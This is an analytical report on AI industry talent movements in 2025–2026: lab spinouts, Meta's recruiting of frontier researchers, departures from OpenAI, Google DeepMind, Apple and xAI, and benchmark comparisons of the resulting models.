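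Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons why new labs lose people. Established companies can pay more in cash, offer shares that are easier to sell, and buy so many chips that suppliers serve them first. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff told the reporters that money was the main cause, and that unclear product plans had also frustrated some employees. The same person thought Simo might have wanted to hurt the lab's fundraising, because investors dislike founders leaving. These claims come from one anonymous source, but the pattern of moves fits them. A founder of a spinout lab can usually go back to the old one, so a rival with enough money can undo part of a departure.

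Murati made Soumith Chintala chief technology officer in Zoph's place. Chintala had helped create PyTorch, a program that most AI researchers use. By mid-March, NVIDIA had invested in the lab, and the lab had agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. The lab also previewed an AI system that works interactively with people. On 15 July, six months after Zoph and Metz left, it released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch, and published the weights.

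Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion weights that uses 41 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. The lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Multiplying 6 by the active weights and by the tokens, the same method used for GPT-3, gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ training operations. That is close to what Anthropic planned for a single model in 2023, and about a fortieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3.

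Such a run would take 10,000 H100s about a month. Renting them would cost roughly $20 million, or 1% of the lab's first funding round. Even if the final run made up only a tenth of the lab's spending on research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, that spending would total about $200 million. The lab could have paid for a bigger run, but it may not have been able to get the chips, or may have wanted to practise on a smaller model first.

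Inkling's makers call it "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". They publish its results on Design Arena, where people compare web apps made by two models without knowing which model made which:

| Model | Design Arena score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1333 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1329 |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight, Chinese) | 1275 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1260 |
| Inkling | 1257 |
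| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1257 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight, Chinese) | 1249 |

If the scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer Inkling's app to Claude Sonnet 5's about 39% of the time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so Inkling was about five months behind on this test, and it was almost level with OpenAI's best public model. But the lab chose which leaderboard to show, and making attractive web apps is a small part of what frontier models do. The lab's remark about Inkling's overall strength implies a longer lag elsewhere.

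Inkling's design draws on DeepSeek-V3, and its post-training used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to 箫 (2026), in *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型*. Starting from public work saved the former OpenAI staff time and let them avoid using their old employer's trade secrets. It also makes Inkling's quality a poor measure of how much they brought from OpenAI, because another competent group could have used the same public materials.

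Public models have also made the time a recent spinout takes to match its old lab a less useful measure. DeepSeek's R1 was free to download a month before Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab, and it was roughly as good as o1, the model OpenAI had previewed by the time she left. Her team could have used R1 to match OpenAI's released products on its first day. Matching what OpenAI had in house and keeping up afterwards were harder, and Thinking Machines Lab has not yet clearly done either.

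### The labs of 2026

David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, left in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round in Europe. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that four of the six people the company later made co-founders were former colleagues from DeepMind. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that mastered the strategy game StarCraft II. Part of the team has therefore worked together before, which the studies of analysts and inventors suggest should help.

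Silver wants Ineffable to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, which frontier labs use mostly to improve models that have already learned from human writing. Ineffable could make progress without producing a competitor to ChatGPT.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research with software that proposes experiments, runs them and uses the results to plan the next ones. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. Dean said that being outside a public company would leave the founders freer to make choices that don't maximise profit (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

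Google invested in Discovery Loop at the start and will supply the startup's computing for at least the first year, GeekWire reports. By early December Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Few spinouts begin on such good terms with the company they leave. The arrangement removes the usual wait for chips but gives Google some influence over a group that might otherwise have become a competitor.

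Other new labs may find chips easier to get than their predecessors did. AIAIAI.FYI also relays a report from the same week that rental prices were falling as sellers tried to clear unsold servers. It is too early to conclude anything from Ineffable's and Discovery Loop's lack of a model.

Reflection, which former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, has the more conventional goal of building an American open-weight model. In October 2026 it was about to release its first. Olson (2026) wrote in *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up* that the model would probably trail the best American models and compete with the best Chinese open ones. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, has compared such models to rocket ships, which take time to build.

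### What separates the labs that got there

| Lab | Main origin of founders | Money raised | Months to first model | Closest approach to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Google and DeepMind | About $12 billion by the end of 2024 | 8 | Led public tests after 23–28 months |
| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta | About €1.1 billion by the end of 2024 | 5 | Near GPT-4 about a year after its release |
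| SSI | OpenAI | About $8 billion by July 2026 | None after 29 | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | About $2 billion in its first round, plus Nvidia's later investment | 17 | About 5 months behind on one test |

Compute is the factor most clearly linked to reaching the frontier. Anthropic and xAI both got there after very large increases in compute. Anthropic probably raised its money partly because of its founders' skill. xAI is better evidence for the effect of compute, because it raised its first $6 billion when its best model was far from the frontier, and Musk's name and fortune probably mattered more to investors than Grok did. But compute alone is not enough. Meta had more AI chips than xAI in early 2025, and its Llama 4 model was still a disappointment.

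The founders' quality explains little of the difference between these labs, but only because it varies so little. They all had people who had done important work at a leading lab. Height would likewise hardly predict success among professional basketball players, although it matters a great deal for getting into the league. To learn how much experience matters, we would need to see well-funded labs without it, and investors rarely fund such labs.

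The effect of a lab's team size is hard to separate from the effect of its purpose. Anthropic had at least 300 staff when it released Claude 3, while SSI has about 50 and Discovery Loop 43. Fifty people could probably train a large model using public methods, but they would struggle to cover data, chips, post-training, testing and customer service to a frontier lab's standard. SSI is small because it doesn't intend to do most of those jobs.

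These cases are hard to read as a test of what defectors can do, mainly because founders often have different goals from the labs they left. A researcher who wants to build the next GPT can do so at OpenAI, with OpenAI's chips, or move to Anthropic or Google. Those who found a company instead often have an idea that their employer won't support. SSI and Ineffable are both bets on different ways of learning, so their lack of a frontier language model isn't evidence that their founders couldn't have built one.

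This excuse fits Thinking Machines Lab less well. Inkling is meant for customers to adapt, and the lab says it balanced cost against performance. But its agreement with Nvidia is explicitly for training frontier models, and Murati hopes customisable models will narrow the gap with OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 箫. The lab's progress once the Vera Rubin systems arrive in 2027 may show whether it was short of compute. If it still trails then, the loss of co-founders will be a more plausible explanation.

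Lists of spinouts can also overstate how often they succeed, because they tend to leave out the ones that gave up. Inflection and Adept, both founded in 2022 by researchers from leading labs, set out to build powerful general models. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and Amazon hired many of Adept's, in deals that also licensed the startups' technology.

A large group that left OpenAI together in a dispute over who should run it would probably want to continue the same work. Its closest precedents are therefore Anthropic and xAI, which set out to build general models and eventually got the compute to do so. They took two to three and a half years to reach the frontier, and both had to find their own chips first.

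## What did Meta's 2025 hiring buy, and how fast?

Meta started from the opposite position to a spinout lab. In early 2025 it had chips, data, cash and apps with more than three billion users, but its models were falling behind, and most of the researchers who wrote the first Llama paper had left. That summer it hired people from the leading labs. If know-how was what Meta lacked, these hires should have improved its models quickly, and Meta did release a much better model the following April. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the new people.

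### The hires and what they cost

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. A version of Maverick tuned for conversation took second place in Chatbot Arena, but the version Meta released to the public came about 32nd. Meta also postponed Behemoth, a much larger model it had announced at the same time.

In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that organises people to label and rate training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with several colleagues to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. This had nearly the same effect as a licence-and-hire deal. Wang had built a data business, so Meta still needed people who had trained a frontier model.

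By late August, when it paused hiring, Meta had recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers. According to press reports, more than 20 came from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and xAI, and two from Anthropic. The recruits covered several of the jobs a lab needs. Trapit Bansal had worked on the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1, and Jack Rae had led pre-training work on Google's Gemini models. Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, became chief scientist of Meta's new AI division.

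Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people got offers that large and that these weren't simple signing bonuses. Press reports put the package for Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's language-model team, at more than $200 million over several years. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly got about $250 million over four years. Much of this pay was in stock that recruits receive only if they stay.

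These sums look less strange beside Meta's spending on buildings and chips. If 50 recruits averaged $100 million each over four years, which is probably too high, they would cost $1.25 billion a year. Meta planned capital spending of $115–135 billion for 2026, according to daily.dev, so the recruits would cost about 1% as much. They would pay for themselves if they made the equipment 1% more useful. The Scale investment is harder to justify this way, because Google and OpenAI cut back their business with Scale once Meta owned half of it.

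Some recruits didn't stay long. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight went back to OpenAI within about a month. Rishabh Agarwal, who had come from Google DeepMind in April, before the main hiring spree, left in August for the startup Periodic Labs. Pang reportedly moved to OpenAI in early 2026 after seven months. Before Meta made Zhao chief scientist, he had reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI. The early leavers were a small share of the group, but even a package the size of Pang's may not keep someone for a year.

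### Nine months to a new model

Meta released Muse Spark, the new division's first model, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a nine-month rebuild of the company's pre-training methods, covering the model's design, how training adjusts its weights, and the choice of data. If that work ran up to the release, it began around July 2025, just as most of the recruits were arriving.

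Muse Spark came fourth on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20, both released in 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026). Those two are stronger than the models that the recruits' old employers were selling in mid-2025, so by public scores the team matched those older models in nine months at most. Anthropic's founders took about 11 months to match GPT-3, and xAI took 17 to match GPT-4, but both had to find their own money and chips first.

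The model was the second-best Artificial Analysis had tested at understanding images, and it led on a hard set of health questions. But it scored 42.5 on ARC-AGI-2, the test of visual puzzles, when the best rivals scored about 76, and it trailed on long office tasks that a model must do by itself. Meta says more than 1,000 physicians helped prepare its health data. Any company with enough money could have hired them, so the lead in health is weak evidence of what the star researchers contributed.

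Alongside Wang's group at Meta, a manager named Saba ran a unit to build what an internal memo called a "data engine" for improving models. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers thought Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was hedging his bets.

Meta then released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, 1.2 in August and 1.3 in September. On 12 October it released the larger Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. It offered Muse Wonder to any developer, but limited Muse Wonder Full to subscribers of its coding tool.

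### The claim of ten times less compute

Meta says its new methods can reach Llama 4 Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the compute. This is the most direct evidence in the case about the value of know-how, because it compares how much compute two training methods need to reach the same level.

Meta trained a series of small models with the new method and fitted a scaling-law curve to how their performance improved with compute. It got the figure by comparing the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

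The result is sensitive to small errors in the curve. In the scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues, ten times more compute cut a model's error by only about 11%. If Meta's curves are similarly flat, a method that lowers the error by 11% at the same compute could match the old method's error with a tenth of the compute. But if the curve's estimate of the error is off by 3% in either direction, the true reduction in compute could be anywhere from about 5.5-fold to 18-fold. Meta also took the measurements itself and chose a disappointing model as the baseline.

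Even taken at face value, the tenfold saving isn't all due to the recruits. Epoch AI estimates that better methods halve the compute needed about every eight months, which implies a saving of about 2.8 times over the year between Maverick and Muse Spark. At that rate, a tenfold saving would take about 27 months. The remaining factor of roughly 3.5 covers both catching up on ground Meta had lost earlier and anything the new team discovered. If methods now improve twice as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, ordinary progress would account for a factor of eight, leaving very little for either.

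Meta also says Muse Spark is much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". Rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their best base models, so the comparison covers mostly open-weight ones. If the claim is right, the team had gone beyond what it could copy from public models. That would be consistent with recruits bringing unpublished methods or the skill to find new ones, but it wouldn't show whether they had caught up with their former labs.

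The value of a better training method depends on how much compute a company has. Meta reported using about 2.4 million chip-hours to train Maverick, which would cost around $6.5 million to rent. A method that cut this by 90% would save about $6 million, less than one of the large pay packages. On a $1 billion training run, the same improvement would save $900 million. A company with enormous data centres therefore has more reason than a startup to pay for know-how.

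### How far behind Meta remained

According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its index in 2026. The tests got harder, so the first Muse Spark's score fell even though the model hadn't changed. It scored 52 in April, then 43 on version 4.1. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* estimates its score on version 4.3.2 at 31. A fair comparison of the two companies has to use scores from the same version.

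The revised April scores and the July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). The August scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the September scores from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the October scores from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Meta's November score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), and Anthropic's from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

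| Month in 2026 | Index version | Meta's model | Leading rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4.1, applied later | Muse Spark, 43 | GPT-5.4, 51 | At least 8 |
| July | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.1, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| August | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.2, 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| September | 4.1.1 | Muse Spark 1.3, 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 4 |
| October | 4.3.2 or 5.0 | Muse Wonder Full, 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |
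| November | 5.0 or 5.0.1 | Muse Wonder, 44 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 21 |

Until September, Meta was catching up. Muse Spark 1.1 matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Muse Spark 1.3 matched Claude Fable 5, which had led the index in June, so the lag was down to about three months. Only some partners could use the version that scored 62, but the public version scored 61.

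In November, Muse Wonder scored 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two scores are comparable, because version 5.0.1 of the index only corrected the marking of one physics test. That test makes up 10% of the index, so even a ten-point change in a model's physics score would move its total by just one point. But Muse Wonder wasn't Meta's best model. If Muse Wonder Full's 56 was already a version 5 score, Meta's best model was 9 points behind Fable. Fable also cost nearly four times as much per task as Muse Wonder ($26.54 against $6.95), so part of its lead reflects longer and more expensive work.

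The change of tests probably hurt Meta too. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives the model a score of 37 on version 5 of the index, down from 62. The model had ranked first on a test of banking customer service, which Artificial Analysis dropped from the index later in September. Version 5 also dropped a scientific programming test on which Muse Spark 1.1 had ranked third. Meta may have been unlucky in which tests were dropped, or its models may have learned to do well on familiar tests without being as capable in general.

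Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) gives some support to the less flattering explanation. Meta compared its models on the kinds of tasks it had trained them for and on unfamiliar ones. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its score on the familiar ones would predict, judging by Muse Spark 1.3's results. Meta credits a larger and stronger base model. So Muse Spark 1.3's scores may have made Meta look closer to the frontier in September than it was.

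But Meta's efficiency kept improving. On version 5, its small Muse Ember model scored 36 in November, one point below Muse Spark 1.3, and cost about a seventeenth as much per task. Meta sets its own prices, so the difference in cost doesn't directly measure the computing saved.

### How much did the hires cause?

The gain from Llama 4 to Muse may not all be due to the hiring. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Llama 4 Maverick at 14 on the version of its index on which Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57. But the Muse models reason at length before answering, and Maverick doesn't. DeepSeek had published a method for training models to do this in January 2025, and Meta could have used it without hiring anyone from OpenAI. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the new team was also training on the outputs of other companies' open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen.

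Meta's compute also grew. Meta trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Llama 4 had already shown that plenty of chips don't guarantee a good model, so Meta may have needed the recruits to use the new chips well. If so, it makes little sense to divide the gain between the recruits and the chips, because neither would have achieved much without the other. Meta had also changed who ran its AI work and how much attention Zuckerberg gave it, and a new leader might have got better results from the old staff.

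The whole industry was speeding up too. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July that Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai had all come within ten points of first place since early June. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two labs had held the lead.

Z.ai is a useful comparison because it is much smaller than Meta and made no such round of hires. Its GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, tied with Muse Spark 1.1 at 51 in July, and its GLM-5.3 scored 60 in September, just behind Muse Spark 1.3. Freely available models passed the first Muse Spark about two months after its release. By mid-June, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 both scored 44 on the version of the index that gave Muse Spark 43 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

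So a company didn't need 50 expensive recruits to reach this level in 2026. Z.ai had a settled team that was already improving, though, and the Llama 4 group apparently wasn't one. The hires gained Meta only a point or two by September if its old staff could have followed Z.ai's path, but more than 40 points if they would have stayed near Maverick's level. The actual gain was presumably somewhere in between, since even a weak team would have copied some of what others had published.

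Outsiders can't narrow this range much. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta kept Muse Spark's size, design and training data secret, whereas it had published a good deal about the Llama models. Without those details, they can't tell whether a method came from a recruit or from a public paper.

The full improvement is probably the most that the hires could have caused, because new chips, published methods and new management also helped. But Meta also reorganised repeatedly during this period. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, and the next month its best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, announced that he was leaving to start a company. If this disruption slowed the work by more than the other factors sped it up, the recruits contributed more than the scores show, but that seems unlikely.

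## How did the labs that lost people fare?

Most labs that lost well-known researchers, to Meta or elsewhere, have kept releasing strong models. The companies that gave up training large models had usually lost their founders and much of their research team at once, and several were also running short of money. No leading lab has yet lost most of its staff, so all the evidence from frontier labs concerns smaller losses than the one that threatened OpenAI in 2023.

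A lab's second release after a departure is usually a better test than its first, which the people who left probably worked on.

### OpenAI's two waves of departures

When Anthropic's founders left around the end of 2020, OpenAI lost about a tenth of its staff, including three of the four people who had run GPT-3's pre-training experiments. OpenAI kept GPT-3 and adapted it for its next language products. It released Codex, a version trained further on computer code, in August 2021, and InstructGPT, a version trained with human ratings to follow instructions, in January 2022. InstructGPT's method built on research that Dario Amodei had helped lead in 2017, but OpenAI still had people who knew how to use it.

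GPT-4 is the better test. OpenAI said in March 2023 that it had spent the previous two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft, so it did most of this work after Anthropic's founders had gone. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 20 months after announcing Amodei's departure. Epoch AI estimates that the run took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3's.

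The departures may still have slowed OpenAI. It took OpenAI 15 months to go from publishing GPT-2 to publishing GPT-3, then another 27 months to finish training GPT-4. But a training run of that size needed new hardware and software no matter who led it. OpenAI also kept Ilya Sutskever, as well as Nick Ryder, the fourth member of the GPT-3 pre-training group. Its staff roughly tripled between early 2020 and early 2023.

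More of the leadership left in the second wave. Sutskever left in May 2024, and John Schulman went to Anthropic in August. In September, Mira Murati, Barret Zoph and the research chief, Bob McGrew, announced their departures on the same day, two weeks after OpenAI released the first version of o1. Alec Radford, lead author of the first two GPT papers, followed in December. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees that autumn, so it lost only a small share of its staff. More than 20 others went to Meta the next summer.

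OpenAI showed o3 in December 2024. It extended the o1 work, so it must have been well under way before September. GPT-4.5, an attempt to build a better model mainly by making it bigger, came out in February 2025. It was expensive to run, and OpenAI stopped offering it to developers within five months. GPT-5 followed in August, 11 months after Murati left. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google's Gemini 3 then beat every competitor and OpenAI declared an internal "code red".

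OpenAI's weak point seems to have been pre-training. SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that the company had not completed a full-scale pre-training run for a widely used new model since GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said soon afterwards that the company had lost some strength in pre-training because it had put so much effort into reasoning. That is a more comfortable explanation for a company to give than a loss of staff. Radford and others with long pre-training experience had left in the same period, so both the focus on reasoning and the departures may have contributed.

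Whatever the cause, OpenAI recovered, even as people kept leaving. In November 2026 its GPT-6.2 Astra was one of only two models ahead of Google's newest, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Axios reports that Zoph, who had returned in January 2026, was leaving again by June.

### Google DeepMind in 2026

Google lost eight prominent researchers in one summer (Mark, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO and four other AI leaders step down*). Noam Shazeer, John Jumper and two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, left in June. Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and the other two founders of Discovery Loop followed in August. Google DeepMind employs thousands of people, but Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had all led Gemini, its main family of models.

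Google's models had begun to fall behind before any of these staff left. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, four points more than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. By early June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models scoring 51 or more on a later, harder version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In May, Google had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month. It missed that date and a later one in July, and never released the model.

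Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize programming ability, Nolan reports. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search business and competing with ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave a more technical reason, saying that the next generation of frontier models needed "much larger base models", according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that some company sources also blamed low morale.

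Google recovered quickly. On 30 September it gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 53 and tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 23 points lower on the same version of the index. Three weeks before Argon's release, Artificial Analysis had named six leading models, none of them Google's. Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Two weeks later, and 12 weeks after Dean's group left, another version of Gemini 4 took first place with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

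Much of this work was probably under way before the departures. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) shows that pre-training for Gemini 4 had started by 22 July, about a month after Shazeer left and two weeks before Dean did. Teams normally choose a model's design and data before pre-training begins, so both men may have influenced those decisions. The remaining staff still had to finish the run and do most of the post-training, which they evidently managed. The next generation of models will better test whether they can also choose a research direction.

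Public scores may somewhat overstate Argon's capability. According to Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Bloomberg reported that some employees had found Argon disappointing in internal testing, which Google denied. But Google released two further improvements by mid-November, and the second ranked third, with a score of 61.

The group that built AlphaFold suffered a heavier loss. *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元* (刘 and 吕, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the original core team has left Google and that the others now work on Gemini, programming, genomics and other projects. Most of the members are still at Google, but they no longer work as a team. Studies of inventors suggest that experience of working together is valuable in itself, so counting only departures would miss part of the loss.

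### What did Alphabet's share price measure?

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell on 5 August 2026, the day Dean's departure became public. At their lowest they were down 5.4%, according to *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026). Reports of the closing loss range from 3.8% to a little over 4%. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind高层变动* (2026) gives the lower figure and puts the loss in market value at about $175 billion.

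Investors must have been reacting to more than the loss of four people's work. Otherwise, they would have been valuing each person at about $44 billion, or 175 times the largest pay package that Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke. Discovery Loop, which employs all four, had raised only $1.2 billion by December.

The timing suggests that the news caused the fall. Alphabet's shares had been up by as much as 1.8% earlier in the day, but dropped just after midday in New York, following a Wall Street Journal report about Dean, according to *Stock Market Update* (2026). By 12:25 they were down 4.1%, while the S&P 500 was almost unchanged and the Nasdaq had lost 0.4%, so the wider market explains very little of the fall. Other communications companies were also falling, partly because investors feared competition from SpaceX, but Meta was down by less than 1%.

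The harder problem is separating Dean's departure from the other news about Google's AI leadership. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind the same afternoon, and Nolan writes that news of Dean's exit broke minutes after Google told its staff about Hassabis. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Investors heard about them almost together, so the share price can't be used to tell how much each one mattered. Hassabis stayed at the company, so his move was a change of management rather than a loss of staff.

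Investors had other reasons to be nervous. Reuters' *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* (2026) describes their unease about Gemini 3.5 Pro two weeks before Dean left. 虎嗅网 counts four AI-related falls in about six weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Largest fall during the day | News |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | More than 7% | Shazeer and Jumper were leaving |
| 16 July | More than 3% | Gemini 3.5 Pro would be late again |
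| Late July | More than 7% | AI spending had pushed quarterly free cash flow below zero for the first time |
| 5 August | 5.4% | Dean's group was leaving and Hassabis was stepping back |

Two of these falls involved no departures. Investors may have read Dean's exit mainly as a sign of trouble with Gemini, since someone in his position would know how the next model was going. They may also have expected others to follow him. If the news made them think Google was ten percentage points more likely to fall permanently behind, and falling behind would cost the company $1.75 trillion, the expected loss would rise by $175 billion, even if Dean's own work were worth a tiny fraction of that.

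Google also kept some access to the group. Besides investing in Discovery Loop, it will collaborate with the company on research into machine-learning systems, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The fall in Google's share price is therefore best understood as a loss of investors' confidence in its AI work. Gemini 4's results that autumn suggest that investors were too pessimistic about the near future, though they may have been thinking about later years.

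### Meta's first Llama team

Meta lost a much larger share of one team. Fourteen researchers wrote the first Llama paper, published in February 2023, and 11 of them had left by the spring of 2025. Several went to Mistral, including two who co-founded it.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, but it had begun training the models in January, before the Mistral founders left. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, about a year after they left. The largest version of Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024 and came close to GPT-4o on many tests. By then Meta had assigned hundreds of people to the project, so the first Llama paper's authors were a small part of the team.

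The disappointing model was Llama 4, released in April 2025. If the departures caused its problems, the effect took about two years to appear. That delay is possible because Llama 3 kept a fairly simple design, close to its predecessors', that the remaining staff could scale up. For Llama 4, Meta switched to a design that uses only part of the network for each token, which required many new choices. SemiAnalysis traced some of the problems with Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, to design decisions, including one that Meta changed partway through training.

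This would fit a team that had kept its working methods but lost some of its judgement. It would equally fit a team with good people and poor management, or one that had bad luck with a difficult new design. Meta later recovered after hiring new researchers and replacing the leadership, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### Apple turns to Google

Apple's language-model team had about 100 people when its head, Ruoming Pang, left for Meta in July 2025. About a dozen others had reportedly left by October. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. Press reports put the price at around $1 billion a year.

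The order of events makes it unlikely that Pang's departure was the main cause. In March 2025, Apple postponed an improved version of Siri, its voice assistant. At the end of June, Bloomberg reported that the company was considering Anthropic's or OpenAI's models for Siri, a week before news of Pang's move. Researchers who learn that their employer may stop using their work have a good reason to look elsewhere. Such departures would then have made it harder for Apple to change its mind.

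In September 2025, after Pang left, Apple began letting app developers use the small language model that runs on its phones and computers, but it had already announced this in June. For its more demanding features, Apple chose to license another company's technology. That was practical for a business that earns its money from devices, and it limited the harm to customers. Licensing would be much less useful to a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which sells access to its own models.

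### xAI after its founders

All 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by the end of March 2026, according to UDDITwork's newsletter article *Elon Musk Built a $250 Billion AI Lab*. Manuel Kroiss, who had led pre-training, was one of the last to leave. Most of the departures came after July 2025, when Grok 4 led Artificial Analysis' index.

xAI's co-founders were a small part of its staff, but they had held many of its most important research jobs. UDDITwork argues that money and computing power cannot replace what they knew. Two weeks before the last of them left, Musk said that xAI had not been "built right the first time around" and needed rebuilding. He was talking partly about its programming tools, which had done badly against competitors'.

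The company, now called SpaceXAI, did better over the next few months than that judgement suggested. On 8 July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, which scored 54 on the index, six points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis. With the company's own coding tool, Grok 4.5 scored 76 on a separate programming index, the same as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tool and four points behind the best system. In late October, its successor, Grok 4.7, did better than Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of long office tasks, although Carbon led the overall index.

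It's unclear how much of Grok 4.5 the co-founders had prepared. Kroiss's group may have begun its pre-training, but the improvement in programming probably came mostly from the rebuild Musk described in March. SpaceXAI fell from first place in July 2025 to six points behind the leader a year later. Its rivals were also spending heavily, and some had much larger research teams, so the departures may explain only part of that decline.

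xAI's assets made it easier to replace the people who left. It had chips, and it could reach hundreds of millions of people through Musk's social network, X. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a share deal that valued the company at $250 billion, even though many of its founders had already left. That price is poor evidence of what outside investors would have paid, because Musk controlled both companies. But the merger gave the remaining staff a wealthy owner, and SpaceX can also earn money by renting its computing capacity to others, including Anthropic.

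### What licence-and-hire deals leave behind

The heaviest losses come from licence-and-hire deals. Four of these deals show what the buyer got and what the remaining company could still do. The prices and staff numbers below come from press reports. 虎嗅网 gives the same figure for Character.AI, which makes a popular app for talking to invented characters.

| Company | Buyer and date | Price | People who moved | Buyer's first notable release with them |
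|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Most of about 70 staff | MAI-1-preview, a language model, after 17 months |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | About two-thirds of about 100 staff | Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser, after 9 months |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | About 30 of about 130 staff | Gemini 2.0 Flash, after 4 months |
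| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | About 40 of about 250 staff | Antigravity, a programming tool, after 4 months |

Dividing the price by the number of people hired gives about $5 million a person at Adept and $90 million at Character.AI. These figures overstate what the buyers paid for people, because the payments also covered technology licences and compensated the startups' investors. Microsoft's total reportedly included about $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. The differences are still large enough to suggest that buyers paid mainly for a few individuals. Character.AI lost less than a quarter of its staff, but those who went to Google included Shazeer.

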